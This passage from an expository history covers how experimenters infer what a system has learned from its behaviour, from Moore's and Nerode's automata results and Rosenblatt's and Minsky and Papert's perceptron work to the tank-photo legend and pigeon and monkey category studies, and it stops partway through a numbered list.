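Two states are *indistinguishable* if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two whole systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they meet the same condition. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives about the smallest example of two different machines that no sequence of inputs can tell apart. One machine has two states, always outputs 0 and never leaves the state it starts in. The other has a single state and also always outputs 0.

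A *reduced* machine is one in which all indistinguishable states have been merged. Given the machine's table, anyone can find it in this way:

1. Group together the states that give the same output.
2. If some input sends two members of a group to different groups, separate them.
3. Repeat until no group splits any further. Each remaining group is one state of the reduced machine.

Calude and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that any other machine of that size with that behaviour differs only in the names of its states. An experimenter observing from outside can therefore discover at most the reduced machine, and the real one may have any number of duplicate states.

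Moore also found that an experiment can destroy the information it is meant to obtain. The following machine has four states. The experimenter knows its whole table but not its starting state.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | S | R |
| Q | 0 | P | R |
| R | 0 | S | S |
| S | 1 | Q | Q |

Every pair of these states is distinguishable. For example, an input of 0 separates P from Q, because P then leads to an output of 1 and Q to an output of 0. But if the first output is 0, no single sequence of inputs is sure to reveal whether the machine started in P, Q or R. If the experimenter enters 0 first, P and R both lead to S, and the experimenter can no longer tell which of them was the starting state. If the experimenter enters 1 first, P and Q both lead to R, and the same problem arises. According to Calude and colleagues, physicists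 have used this result as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

The experimenter can solve the problem with two copies of the machine in the same starting state, by entering 0 into one and 1 into the other. The next outputs are 1 and 0 for P, 0 and 0 for Q, and 1 and 1 for R. Trained networks have the advantage that a tester with the file of weights can copy and restart them as often as necessary, which Hunter could not do with his raccoons.

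### How many machines fit a finite experiment

So far the experimenter has known the machine's table. Without it, no finite experiment can identify the machine. Suppose the experimenter enters a thousand inputs and every output is 0. The machine may have a single state and always output 0. Or it may have 1,002 states, count its inputs, and output its first 1 after input 1,001. Entering a thousand more inputs would not settle the question, because a larger counter would fit those results too. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, even one on many copies of the machine, a machine that behaves differently in some other experiment would have given the same results.

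A known limit on the number of states changes this, because only finitely many different tables are possible. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) shows how long the test sequences need to be if the machine answers "yes" or "no" at the end of each sequence and the tester can restart it. If two such machines with *r* and *s* states behave differently, they differ on some sequence shorter than *r* × *s*. So two machines with at most two states each and the same two possible inputs always behave alike if they agree on all 15 sequences of up to three inputs, counting the empty one.

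With a limit of three states, the same method takes 511 sequences, and with seven states and ten possible inputs it takes more than 10<sup>48</sup>. Moore showed that identification is also possible with a single machine that the experimenter cannot restart, if the machine is reduced and can get from every state to every other. Without that last condition, an early input might make it impossible for the machine to reach states that the experimenter has not examined. Later mathematicians proved identification theorems for other kinds of system, including neural networks.

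Trying every sequence is wasteful, but some machines are slow to identify by any method. Moore's example was a combination lock. Such a lock might have seven states and a keypad with the digits 0 to 9. It starts in the first state. The correct digit moves it to the next state, and a wrong digit sends it back to the first. Only the seventh state outputs "open", and the others output "closed", so opening the lock takes six correct digits in a row.

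Each of the six digits has ten possible values, so there are 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, such locks. In general, there are *m*<sup>*n*−1</sup> locks with *n* states and *m* possible inputs. Each new digit can complete at most one untried combination, so an unlucky tester will have to enter about a million digits, whatever order he chooses. After 10,000 failed combinations he has ruled out only 1% of the locks, and his results are also consistent with a box that never opens.

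The lock is hard to identify even though it needs little memory. It only has to retain how many correct digits it has received in a row, which takes less than three bits. The tester needs the million steps only when starting without a hypothesis, and can check a definite claim, such as that the combination is 407215, with six digits.

### Nerode's equivalence of histories

Moore compared a machine's hidden states. The mathematician Anil Nerode found a way to compare input histories instead, which the experimenter knows because he supplied them. Nerode published the idea in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958) for a rather complicated kind of machine, and Rabin and Scott simplified it for machines that answer "yes" or "no". Two histories *x* and *y* are equivalent if, for every continuation *z*, the machine gives the same answer after *x* followed by *z* as after *y* followed by *z*.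 Equivalent histories form a class, and the number of classes is the smallest number of internal states a machine with this behaviour can have.

The proof has two parts. If two histories left a machine in the same state, every continuation would produce the same answer after both, so histories from different classes must leave it in different states. The machine therefore needs at least one state per class. One state per class is also enough, because a machine can use the classes themselves as its states. Each new input moves it from the class of the history so far to the class of the history with that input added.

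In another of Hunter's experiments, the temporal maze, Graham describes an animal that repeatedly returns to the same choice point and has to turn right, right, left, left. Nothing at the choice point indicates which turn is due, so the animal can only go by what has happened before. If the sequence then starts again and an ideal machine performs the task, the machine's history is the number of runs it has completed.

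| Runs completed | Turn due now | Turn due after one more run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | right |
| 1 | right | left |
| 2 | left | left |
| 3 | left | right |
| 4 | right | right |

The machine must turn right both after no runs and after one run, but these histories are not equivalent, because after one more run the correct turns differ. The histories of no runs and four runs are equivalent, because the correct turns agree however long the task continues. The histories fall into four classes, so any machine that performs the task indefinitely needs at least four states, or two bits of memory. A machine that stored only its last turn would have too few states, because the correct turn after a right turn is sometimes right and sometimes left. Graham reports that rats learned this task with difficulty if at all, while later experiments found that children and some other animals could do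 it.

Nerode's classes refine the criterion based on history, under which a single difference in response shows that a system has retained something. Counting the classes shows how many kinds of history the system must distinguish, and researchers have since used the same idea to test language models. A finite test can establish a minimum number of states. If a tester finds twenty histories and, for each pair, a continuation that produces different answers, a deterministic machine must have at least twenty states. Establishing a maximum requires outside knowledge, such as Moore's limit on size.

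Some behaviour requires infinitely many states. Rabin and Scott give the example of a machine that answers "yes" only if its input consists of some zeros, a single 1, and then the same number of zeros again. Each number of opening zeros forms its own class, because each requires a different number of closing zeros. No finite test could show that a system can do this for any number of zeros, since a finite machine that counts high enough would also pass.

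The minimum may also be much smaller than the memory a machine physically has. Suppose a machine in Hunter's maze counts its runs from 0 to 99, then starts again at 0, and turns right whenever the count leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by four. It has 100 states, but because 100 is a multiple of four, it behaves exactly like the machine with four states. Another machine might write down the time of every run and never consult the record. The record is physically there, but the criterion does not count it as memory, because no response depends on it.

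The answers also don't show where a system keeps the information it uses. Rabin and Scott considered a machine that can move back and forth along its written input and reread it any number of times. They report that a machine that reads the input only once, with a suitable finite memory, can do everything the rereading machine can. An experimenter who sees only the final answers therefore cannot tell whether a machine is rereading or remembering. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the input before the machine answers, much as the maze experimenters wiped away the scent.

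## Squares and circles in the perceptron, 1957 to 1969

Klüver's method produces a list of the changes that leave an animal's response the same. In *How We Know Universals*, Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch (1947) asked how a network of nerve cells could ignore such changes. They used "universal" to mean what many appearances have in common, such as a chord recognised at any pitch or a shape recognised at any size. They related these appearances by a mathematical group of transformations. In a group, making any two changes in succession has the same effect as a single change in the group, and every change can be undone by a change in the group. For example, the shifts of a picture up, down and sideways form a group.

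Pitts and McCulloch described two mechanisms. One converts every appearance to a standard one, for example by moving and resizing a figure before comparing it. The other computes a quantity for every transformed version of the picture and averages the results. A shifted picture has the same set of shifted versions as the original, so it has the same average.

Averaging gives invariance, but it can destroy selectivity. Suppose the quantity is 1 if the top left cell of a grid is dark and 0 if light, and that a figure shifted off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The average over all shifts is then the proportion of dark cells, which is the same for a square and a circle of equal area. To tell them apart, the network must average something that depends on how the dark cells are arranged.

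Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, rejected the idea of a standard form. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), he called a system based on one extremely cumbersome and said it would not explain how anyone recognises things that change shape, such as a man or an ocean wave. He assumed instead that similarity has to be learned, so that to an untrained system two squares are no more alike than a square and a circle. With the perceptron, he tried to show that a network with mostly random connections could learn it.

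### How a simple perceptron learns

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine with three kinds of unit. Sensory points make up the retina and are either on or off. Each association unit, or A-unit, receives signals from several sensory points scattered at random over the retina. Some of these connections excite it and others inhibit it, and it fires if the total signal reaches a fixed threshold. A-units send signals to response units, and the A-units that feed a particular response form its source-set.

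Only one thing changes with experience. Each A-unit has a "value", which is the strength of its output. In the simplest version, an A-unit gains one unit of value for each unit of time in which it is active, and keeps it. An experiment with squares and circles has four steps:

1. The experimenter shows a square and forces response 1. The active A-units in the source-set of response 1 gain value.
2. The experimenter shows a circle and forces response 0, and the active A-units in the other source-set gain value.
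3. The experimenter shows the original square again. Some of the A-units that it activates also responded to the circle, but the source-set of response 1 should still send the stronger signal.
4. The experimenter shows a different square, chosen at random.

Rosenblatt called the third step trivial in a sense, since nobody can train a machine on every possible square. He called the fourth step critical. He warned that one square and one circle were too few for a reliable result, and suggested 100 to 200 squares at various positions and angles, with a similar sample of circles.

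A perceptron retains an experience as a preference for a particular response, spread over many A-units that also take part in other associations. Removing some of the A-units would weaken all the associations a little without deleting any single one. Rosenblatt opposed the theory that the brain instead stores coded images, from which anyone who knew the code could reconstruct what an organism had seen.

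### Two probabilities of a correct response

Rosenblatt measured learning in two ways, both after training the perceptron and freezing its values. P<sub>r</sub> is the probability of a correct response when the experimenter repeats the training stimuli at the same places on the retina. P<sub>g</sub>, the "probability of correct generalization", is the probability of a correct response to a new series of stimuli from the same classes, at positions chosen independently of the training positions. The new stimuli may also differ in size or angle.

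He found that one approximate formula covers both. Apart from a factor for the chance that any A-unit responds at all, the probability is the area under the normal curve to the left of

Z = (c<sub>1</sub>n + c<sub>2</sub>) / √(c<sub>3</sub>n² + c<sub>4</sub>n)

where *n* is the number of training stimuli for each response. The constant c<sub>1</sub> reflects what the test stimulus gains from other members of its class, and c<sub>2</sub> what it gains from its own earlier appearance in training. For P<sub>g</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> is therefore zero. When Z is zero, the area is 0.5, which is chance.

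Rosenblatt first applied the formula to patterns with nothing in common. The experimenter might make 1,000 pictures out of random points, then train the perceptron to give one response to the first 500 and the other response to the rest. A picture's group is then unrelated to its content, so c<sub>1</sub> is zero and P<sub>g</sub> stays at 0.5 however long the training lasts. P<sub>r</sub> can exceed 0.5, because c<sub>2</sub> is positive, but it falls back towards chance as the number of pictures grows. The perceptron can memorise arbitrary groupings up to a point, but it cannot extend them to new pictures. Researchers later made a similar comparison by training deep networks on randomly labelled images.

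With squares and circles, c<sub>1</sub> is positive. As *n* grows, c<sub>2</sub> becomes negligible beside c<sub>1</sub>n, and Z approaches c<sub>1</sub>/√c<sub>3</sub> for old and new stimuli alike. For a perceptron with 100 A-units in each source-set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, Rosenblatt predicted a 0.92 probability of a correct response to a shape it had seen and 0.85 to a random new one. With unlimited training, both probabilities would converge on 0.887, so performance would get slightly worse on old shapes and improve on new ones. More A-units would bring both probabilities close to 1. These numbers came from the theory, but he reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed all its main predictions.

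Rosenblatt took the common limit as proof that the machine could form perceptual generalizations, but the 0.85 is better evidence. A retina with a finite number of points can hold only finitely many different squares, so a perceptron that keeps receiving random ones will eventually have seen them all. No new squares are then left to test it on, so the two probabilities have to agree.

### Why overlap was enough

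The perceptron can do better than chance on new figures if they activate many of the same A-units as old figures of the same class. Rosenblatt stated this as a condition on three probabilities:

P<sub>c12</sub> < P<sub>a</sub> < P<sub>c11</sub>

P<sub>a</sub> is the proportion of all A-units that a stimulus activates. P<sub>c11</sub> is the probability that an A-unit responding to one member of a class also responds to another member, and P<sub>c12</sub> is the probability that it also responds to a member of the other class. An A-unit that responds to one square must therefore be more likely than average to respond to another square and less likely than average to respond to a circle.

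In the simple perceptron, these probabilities depend on how many retinal points two figures share. A solid three-by-three square covers nine points. It still covers six of them after moving one column to the side, three after two columns, and none after three. Rosenblatt acknowledged that similarity in such a system depends on "coincident areas", not on contours or outlines.

A small example shows how this can separate two shapes. Let one class be these nine-point squares and the other a nine-point cross, made of two five-point bars that share their middle point. The experimenter trains the perceptron on both figures in every position, well away from the edges. Suppose each source-set has one A-unit for every possible set of three points, and the unit fires only if all three are on. Each training square then adds to the signal for a test figure the number of three-point sets that the two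 figures share. The table gives the totals over all training positions, along with the totals for A-units connected to one or two points.

| Test figure | Training figures | Single points shared | Pairs shared | Sets of three shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | squares | 81 | 140 | 184 |
| Square | crosses | 81 | 102 | 90 |
| Cross | crosses | 81 | 92 | 104 |
| Cross | squares | 81 | 102 | 90 |

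If each A-unit has only one connection, the signals are equal and don't determine the perceptron's response. With two connections, it classifies the square correctly but classifies the cross as a square, by 102 to 92. With three, it classifies both correctly. This fits Rosenblatt's statement that most simple geometrical forms can meet his condition if the designer chooses the parameters properly. If the forms don't meet it, he said, the perceptron may give the response for the other class.

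A correct answer may depend heavily on the test figure nearly matching a training figure. In this example, one of the training crosses coincides exactly with the test cross and contributes 84 of the 104. Without that cross in the training, the total drops to 20, against 90 for the squares, and the perceptron gives the wrong answer. This matters less for large solid figures, because moving them by one column changes only a small part of their area.

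Rosenblatt stressed, correctly as a description of the mechanism, that the perceptron does not recognise forms by matching them against stored images. But a machine that stored every training picture, and counted the sets of three that each shared with the test picture, would arrive at exactly the totals in the table. It would answer every picture as the perceptron does, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two. For squares and circles on a grid, the perceptron is in effect a refined version of the overlap rule.

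### The stricter criterion of 1962

By the time of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt no longer counted this performance as true generalization, although the machine's responses to squares and circles had not changed. The clear test was now pure generalization, with no shared input points, and he wrote that the simplest perceptrons have no capability for it. He counted their success on overlapping figures as discrimination.

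His own formula for overlap explains the failure. When connections are random, the chance that an A-unit responds to both of two stimuli depends only on their sizes and how much they overlap. Suppose the experimenter trains a perceptron on squares and circles of equal area in the left half of the retina, then shows it a square in the right half. The new square overlaps none of the old squares or circles. Some A-units may still respond to both old and new figures if their thresholds are low, but on average they favour neither response.

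Rosenblatt also distinguished forced generalization, in which the experimenter teaches a criterion of similarity, from spontaneous generalization, in which nobody supplies one. In 1958 he had made large claims for spontaneous classification. A perceptron that reinforced whatever response it happened to give tended to end up giving the same response to everything. But Rosenblatt reported that if the values of its A-units decayed in proportion to their size, it would settle into giving a different response to each of two dissimilar classes, and that simulations had shown this. A tester who finds such a division still has to determine what it depends on, since the classes may differ in which points they cover as well as in shape.

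*Principles of Neurodynamics* set out a series of tests for any model of the brain and assessed how perceptrons did on most of them.

| Test | What the system has to do | How perceptrons stood, according to Rosenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Respond differently to two stimuli or classes | Simple perceptrons performed quite respectably |
| Generalization | Transfer a response to a similar stimulus | Simple perceptrons could not do so without shared points |
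| Figure detection | Find a figure against a background or among other patterns | They showed little resemblance to people |
| Quantitative judgement | Estimate size, distance or position | They could learn graded responses, but nobody had studied accuracy or transfer |
| Sequence recognition | Recognise movements or sounds | Suitable designs could manage simple cases, but dividing speech into words was a serious problem |
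| Relation recognition | Report, for example, whether one figure is above another | Simple perceptrons had to learn every case by rote |
| Program learning | Carry out a learned sequence of behaviour | Feedback from the response units gave some of the necessary ability |
| Selective recall | Produce information about a given time, place or subject on demand | Systems capable of program-controlled behaviour could probably do it |

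He left out visual illusions, even though rival theories relied on them. He thought they probably depend on inessential details of the brain, and that a model should first account for correct perception. In his view, the ultimate test of a model was whether it could predict something about living creatures that nobody had yet observed.

The test for relations is as strict as the one for pure generalization. Rosenblatt wanted the experimenter to train the system on examples of a relation and then test it with figures that neither resemble the training figures nor fall on the same part of the retina. For the relation "inside", the training might use triangles inside and outside circles on the left, and the test a cross inside or outside a square on the right. A system that had learned each training picture separately would have no basis for answering. Rosenblatt had already recognised in 1958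 that relations were a problem for the perceptron. It could learn to name a stimulus's colour if the stimulus was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but naming the object left of the square was generally too difficult.

### "Cognitive" and "memory" as operational terms

In the same book, Rosenblatt called a system "cognitive" if information can control its responses. The term always applies to a particular kind of information and a particular class of responses. In his example, a man who stops at a red light but can't say why is cognitive of the signal in movement but not in speech. Conversely, an unskilled pianist may be able to say that he played a wrong note but unable to stop his fingers from playing it.

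Rosenblatt took the same approach to awareness. He proposed to ask what a system can discriminate, attend to or remember under stated conditions, and to bypass the question of what awareness is. An experimenter could then say only that the system acts as if it were conscious.

Rosenblatt held that any lasting change in a system, whatever its physical form, may act as a memory trace. He defined a perceptron's memory state as the values of all its variable connections at a given time. The experimenter can read these values directly, like Ashby's observer who can see both parts of the box, but cannot work back from them with certainty to the pictures that produced them. Rosenblatt also distinguished a change in behaviour that results from experience, which most of his tests involve, from the recall of a particular person or place. A perceptron that tells squares from circles has memory in the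 first sense, but it cannot identify which squares it was shown.

### An extra layer

Rosenblatt turned to networks with more layers to achieve similarity generalization. For example, a set of A-units might each respond to the same arrangement of three points, but at a different place on the retina. If they all send signals to one unit in a second layer that fires whenever any of them does, that unit will respond to the arrangement anywhere. A response learned from a square on the left can then carry over to a square on the right.

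Pure generalization was a problem for the simplest perceptrons, but not for every network Rosenblatt considered. He analysed four-layer perceptrons in which fixed connections provide this ability, and others whose intermediate connections adapt. He also analysed networks in which connections between A-units serve as a counterpart to the four-layer design. He left the recognition of abstract relations to the part of his book on feedback and problems for future study.

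Position invariance of this kind can reduce selectivity. The second-layer unit in the illustration does not register where the arrangement was, so a picture with all the right parts in the wrong places might activate the same units as a square. A tester would need pictures like the four disconnected corners to check this.

### The group-invariance theorem

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what a perceptron could do with the best possible weights, whether or not it could learn them. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they pointed out that much was already known about how perceptrons learn, but hardly anybody had asked which geometrical properties a perceptron could recognize.

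Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons* (1969), defined the machine as one that weighs evidence. Let X be the set of dark cells in a picture, and let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on be simple tests of X, each with the result 0 or 1. These tests do the work of A-units. The perceptron answers "yes" if

α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(X) + α<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub>(X) + … > θ

where the α's are weights and θ is a threshold. A property has order *k* if a perceptron can recognise it with tests that each depend on at most *k* cells, and cannot do so with tests that depend on fewer.

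The group-invariance theorem concerns properties that stay the same under a group of transformations, as being a square does when the picture shifts. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, state its conditions exactly. The retina must be finite, and the collection of tests must include every transformed version of each test in it, as well as a constant test that always gives 1. For shifts, the opposite edges of the grid must also join up. If a perceptron can recognise the property at all under these conditions, it can do so with equal weights for all tests that are transformed versions of one another. The proof uses averaging, as Pitts and McCulloch's mechanism did:

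1. Take any weights that work, and use the constant test to absorb the threshold. The total S(X) is then positive if X has the property, and zero or negative if it does not.
2. Shift the picture. This does not affect whether it has the property, so S is positive for every shifted version of a picture that has it and never positive for any version of a picture that lacks it.
3. Add up S over all the shifts. The new total, T(X), is positive in exactly the same cases as S(X), so it gives the same answers.
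4. Applying a test to a shifted picture is the same as applying a shifted test to the original picture. Collect the terms of T(X) accordingly. Every shifted version of a given test now has the same weight, because each has received the same contributions.

The total therefore depends only on how many tests of each type the picture passes, not on where it passes them. If each test looks at a single cell, all the weights are equal, because any cell can be shifted onto any other. The perceptron can then only compare the number of dark cells with a threshold. However it is trained, it cannot tell a nine-cell square from a nine-cell cross in every position, which is why the single-point totals in the earlier table are all 81.

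Minsky and Papert showed that if each test depends on two cells, the perceptron can use only the number of pairs of dark cells separated by each distance and direction. Rotating a figure by half a turn turns it upside down but leaves these numbers unchanged. Such a perceptron therefore cannot distinguish an upright triangle from an inted one in every position, though Lashley's rats learned to distinguish such triangles on his jumping stand. Tests of three cells are enough to recognise hollow squares and solid rectangles, and tests of four are enough for complete circles.

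The theorem therefore shows what perceptrons would need to recognise squares at any position, not that they cannot do so. A grid of 16 by 16 cells has 2,763,520 sets of three cells, while the perceptron for which Rosenblatt predicted 0.85 had 200 A-units. Learning is another difficulty. In the example with squares and crosses, training in every position gave equal values to all shifted versions of a unit. But if the training figures appear only on the left, units that need three dark cells on the right are never active and gain no value. Equal weights would solve the problem, but the training rule has no way to copy weights from the units on the left to those on the right.

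The same proof can support a conclusion about a machine's insides. Rearranging the cells of a picture does not affect whether the number of dark cells is odd. Minsky and Papert showed that it is enough to consider tests of whether all the cells in a given set are dark. By the theorem, all tests of sets of the same size can have equal weight. If there are *m* dark cells, the total is then a polynomial in *m* whose degree is at most the size of the largest set. As *m* goes from 0 to 256 on the 16 by 16 grid, the answer must change 256 times, and a polynomial needs a degree of at least 256 to change sign that often. A tester can therefore conclude, without opening the machine, that at least one of its units depends on all 256 cells, but only if the tester knows that the machine is a perceptron and that it gives the right answer for every picture.

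Combining two easy properties can also produce a hard one. A perceptron can tell whether more than half the cells in the left half of a grid are dark using only tests of single cells, and it can do the same for the right half. But Bruce and Easdown, who repaired a gap in Minsky and Papert's proof, showed that the order needed to tell whether both halves are mostly dark exceeds any fixed limit as the grid grows, and so does the order needed to tell whether at least one half is. A kind of perceptron that can recognise each property separately may therefore not be able to recognise the two together. Minsky and Papert noted that a second layer removes this difficulty, but not the difficulty of telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

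Minsky and Papert objected partly to how people interpreted the successes of earlier perceptron experiments. A theorem guaranteed that training would eventually find suitable weights if any existed. They replied that a machine with finitely many settings could also find them by trying every setting, so the important question was how long learning takes. They reported that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder, and that making the machine larger seldom helped much. They suspected that even the successes usually came from a small part of the network. A good score on squares and circles could not confirm or rule this out, because the test measured only the final response.

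### The network that supposedly learned the weather

Many textbooks and lectures illustrate the danger of such scores with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classified all 100 photographs that the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs. The researchers then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

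The reasoning in the story is sound. Photographs held back from the same collection would share the difference in weather, so a perfect score on them could not rule out the shortcut, just as testing Geirhos and colleagues' network on more pictures of the same kind could not show that it had learned location. The mistake even seems natural in light of the theorem, since a position-invariant perceptron with single-cell tests can only compare total brightness with a threshold. But nobody has found a record of the experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects dozens of versions, found that they differ in almost every detail. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In a version that Minsky told in 2011, the difference came from how somebody had developed the film.

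Most of the citations lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who told the story in a 1992 article. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), an earlier search for the source, points out that the article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book repeats it almost word for word without that warning. Neither the article nor the book gives a source.

The tank story probably began with a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* identifies the best candidate for the research as work by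 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither he nor the paper mentions a failure, and the project's image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

Fredkin's suggestion was a reasonable hypothesis, and four sets of photographs, with and without tanks in both kinds of weather, would have tested it. There is no sign that anyone ran this test, so the story is not evidence that a network ever made the mistake. The story may not always have been about a network, since one contributor to the investigation recalled hearing it in 1984 about pigeons.

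## Telling a category from memorised examples in animals, 1964 to 1998

The rats in Zoccolan and colleagues' experiment only had to tell two objects apart. Everyday categories such as "person" or "tree" are harder to test, because they have no fixed list of members and their members differ in size, colour and outline. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, at Harvard University, tested pigeons on the category "person". They showed five birds more than 1,200 colour slides, about 80 in a session. Around half the slides contained at least one person, and pecking a key brought food only while one of these was on the screen. The people varied in number, age, clothing and position, and other objects often hid part of them. The pigeons learned quickly, and they also sorted slides they had never seen.

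According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland thought the pigeons found the task so easy because they already had the concept "people" and applied it to the photographs. Dittrich and Adam doubt that birds see photographs as humans do. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have evolved separately since. A pigeon might therefore sort the slides correctly without seeing people in them.

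### Trees, water and one woman

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to three other classes. Each of the eleven pigeons learned one class. In most sessions the birds saw 80 pictures from a pool of about 500 to 700. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with only new pictures.

| Class | Different pictures | Examples of pictures outside the class | Average score on new pictures |
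|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1,840 | Celery; a vine on a cement wall | 0.85 |
| Water | 1,760 | Bananas in cellophane bags; snow and ice | 0.79 |
| One particular woman | 1,600 | Her husband in her scarf; another woman in her apartment | 0.79 |

Every picture in the class is paired with every picture outside it, and the score is the proportion of pairs in which the bird pecked faster at the picture in the class. Chance is therefore 0.5. With 40 pictures of each kind there are 1,600 pairs, so a score of 0.79 means the bird ranked about 1,264 of them correctly. The experimenters counted only the pecks before the first food arrived, because after that the bird could have used the food to tell that the picture was in the class.

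They also considered a Clever Hans effect, in which an unintended cue, such as a flicker of light or a noise from the switching circuits, gave the answer away. To check, they picked 80 new pictures that looked easy to them and 80 that looked hard. Such a cue would accompany a barely visible tree as reliably as an obvious one, but nine of the eleven birds fell to about chance on the hard pictures. Results on the easy pictures were less consistent, and two birds that saw them just after the hard ones failed on them too. Still, most of the pigeons were clearly using something in the pictures related to what people see there.

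Herrnstein and colleagues argued that the pigeons could not be relying on a common element. Some of the trees were not green, leafy or upright, and the birds rejected the celery even though it was green and leafy. They thought pigeons respond to clusters of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. They also thought that inheritance must play a part, though nobody could be born with a concept of one woman living in Cambridge, Massachusetts, around 1970. They suggested that a set of examples fits countless classes and that innate tendencies narrow the choice in much the same way for pigeons as for people.

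This argument depends heavily on the experimenters' failure to find a common element. Several crude cues together, such as certain colours and textures, might have produced a score of 0.8 even if no single cue could.

### How much a pigeon can memorise

A pigeon that responds correctly to new pictures is doing more than recalling a list of old ones. It may still be using a refined version of the overlap rule, storing many pictures and giving each new one the response that goes with the stored pictures most like it. Chase and Heinemann defend a theory of this type in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*. They assume that pigeons remember individual events, each consisting of a stimulus, a response and its outcome, and need no separate summary of what the stimuli have in common.

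Such a theory requires a large memory. Vaughan and Greene tested pigeons' memory in 1984 with 320 slides, which they divided at random into 160 that brought food and 160 that did not. Since nothing else distinguished the two groups, the pigeons had to learn individual slides. They did, and they remembered some of what they had learned for at least two years.

Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) point out that this does not mean the birds remembered all 320 pictures, because they could have scored above chance by remembering far fewer. In their own experiment, two pigeons learned whether to go left or right for each picture, with the correct side randomly assigned. The experimenters kept adding pictures for 700 sessions. At the end, one bird was right 73% of the time on a set of 1,825 pictures.

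We can estimate how many pictures the bird remembered by assuming that it is always right about those and guesses the rest. If it remembers a fraction *m*, its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2. At 73% accuracy, *m* is 0.46, or about 840 pictures. Cook and colleagues estimated around 830 for both birds. They note that a much larger number of partial memories could have given the same result.

Herrnstein's pool of 500 to 700 pictures was therefore small enough for a pigeon to memorise much of it. A good score on old pictures is then no evidence that the pigeon learned a category, so the argument rests mainly on its scores on new ones. Herrnstein and colleagues reported that their birds often did better on new pictures than on old ones, which seems to count against memory. But *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) reports that pigeons trained on only ten pictures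 from each of four classes were 81% right on those pictures and 64% right on new ones.

They also describe an experiment by Ramesh Bhatt that varied the number of training pictures. His pigeons had to peck one of four keys to classify each picture as a cat, flower, car or chair, so chance accuracy was 25%.

| Training pictures per class | Days to reach 70% right | Right on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
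| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

The birds trained on more pictures learned more slowly but transferred better to new ones. Both results fit the theory that the birds stored examples, because twelve pictures take longer to memorise than one, and a new cat is more likely to resemble one of twelve remembered cats than a single remembered cat. The better transfer would also fit the theory that the birds gradually worked out what cats have in common, so it cannot be used to choose between the two theories.

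### Backgrounds and patches of red

In 1983, Sharon Greene showed that pigeons' responses could depend heavily on details unrelated to the intended category. In one experiment, the birds had to respond to the first showing of a scene but not to its repetition. Greene used two nearly identical photographs of each scene, taken by hand in quick succession. The pigeons learned the task, but their performance broke down when she reversed the order of the two slides. The reversal would not have mattered to a bird that had learned about repetition, but these birds had mostly learned the tiny differences between the slides.

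In another experiment, the category was a particular person. After training, Greene showed the pigeons new slides in which that person appeared in scenes that had not been paired with food. The pigeons responded as if the person were absent. When Greene removed the person from scenes that had been paired with food, they still responded as if the person were there. The pigeons had appeared to recognise the person, but their responses depended on the background.

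But memorised backgrounds cannot explain correct responses to people in new scenes. The background's influence also depends on the training. In a later experiment in Vienna, two pigeons that had earned food for pecking at pictures of people responded correctly when new people appeared against backgrounds from the no-person slides. Two others, which had earned food for pecking at pictures without people, responded at an intermediate rate. With only two birds in each group, this is weak evidence of a general difference, but it shows that the background does not always control the response.

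The other possible explanation is that the animal has learned a simple cue that happens to accompany the category. In 1988 Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to distinguish slides with people from slides without them. The monkeys transferred what they had learned to new slides, and their scores alone would have supported the claim that they had a concept of a person. But their errors suggested that they were using a simple cue, because they tended to choose pictures without people if these contained patches of red.

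Red could be a useful shortcut if it appears more often in photographs of people than in others. As in the tank story, new slides from the same collection would probably share this bias. The monkeys' errors involved red things that were not people, which suggests that they used the shortcut but does not prove that they used only red. A direct test would need pictures with and without red, both of people and of scenes without people. Herrnstein and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with water by including shiny, smooth and blue things among the pictures without water.

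### The pseudo-category control

In 1988 Edward Wasserman and his colleagues Kiedinger and Bhatt found a way to measure how much a category contributes beyond memory for its members. They compared real categories with *pseudo-categories*, arbitrary groupings that an animal can learn only by memorising the members, much like the randomly grouped patterns in Rosenblatt's calculations of 1958. Their experiment had four steps:

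1. Collect photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs.
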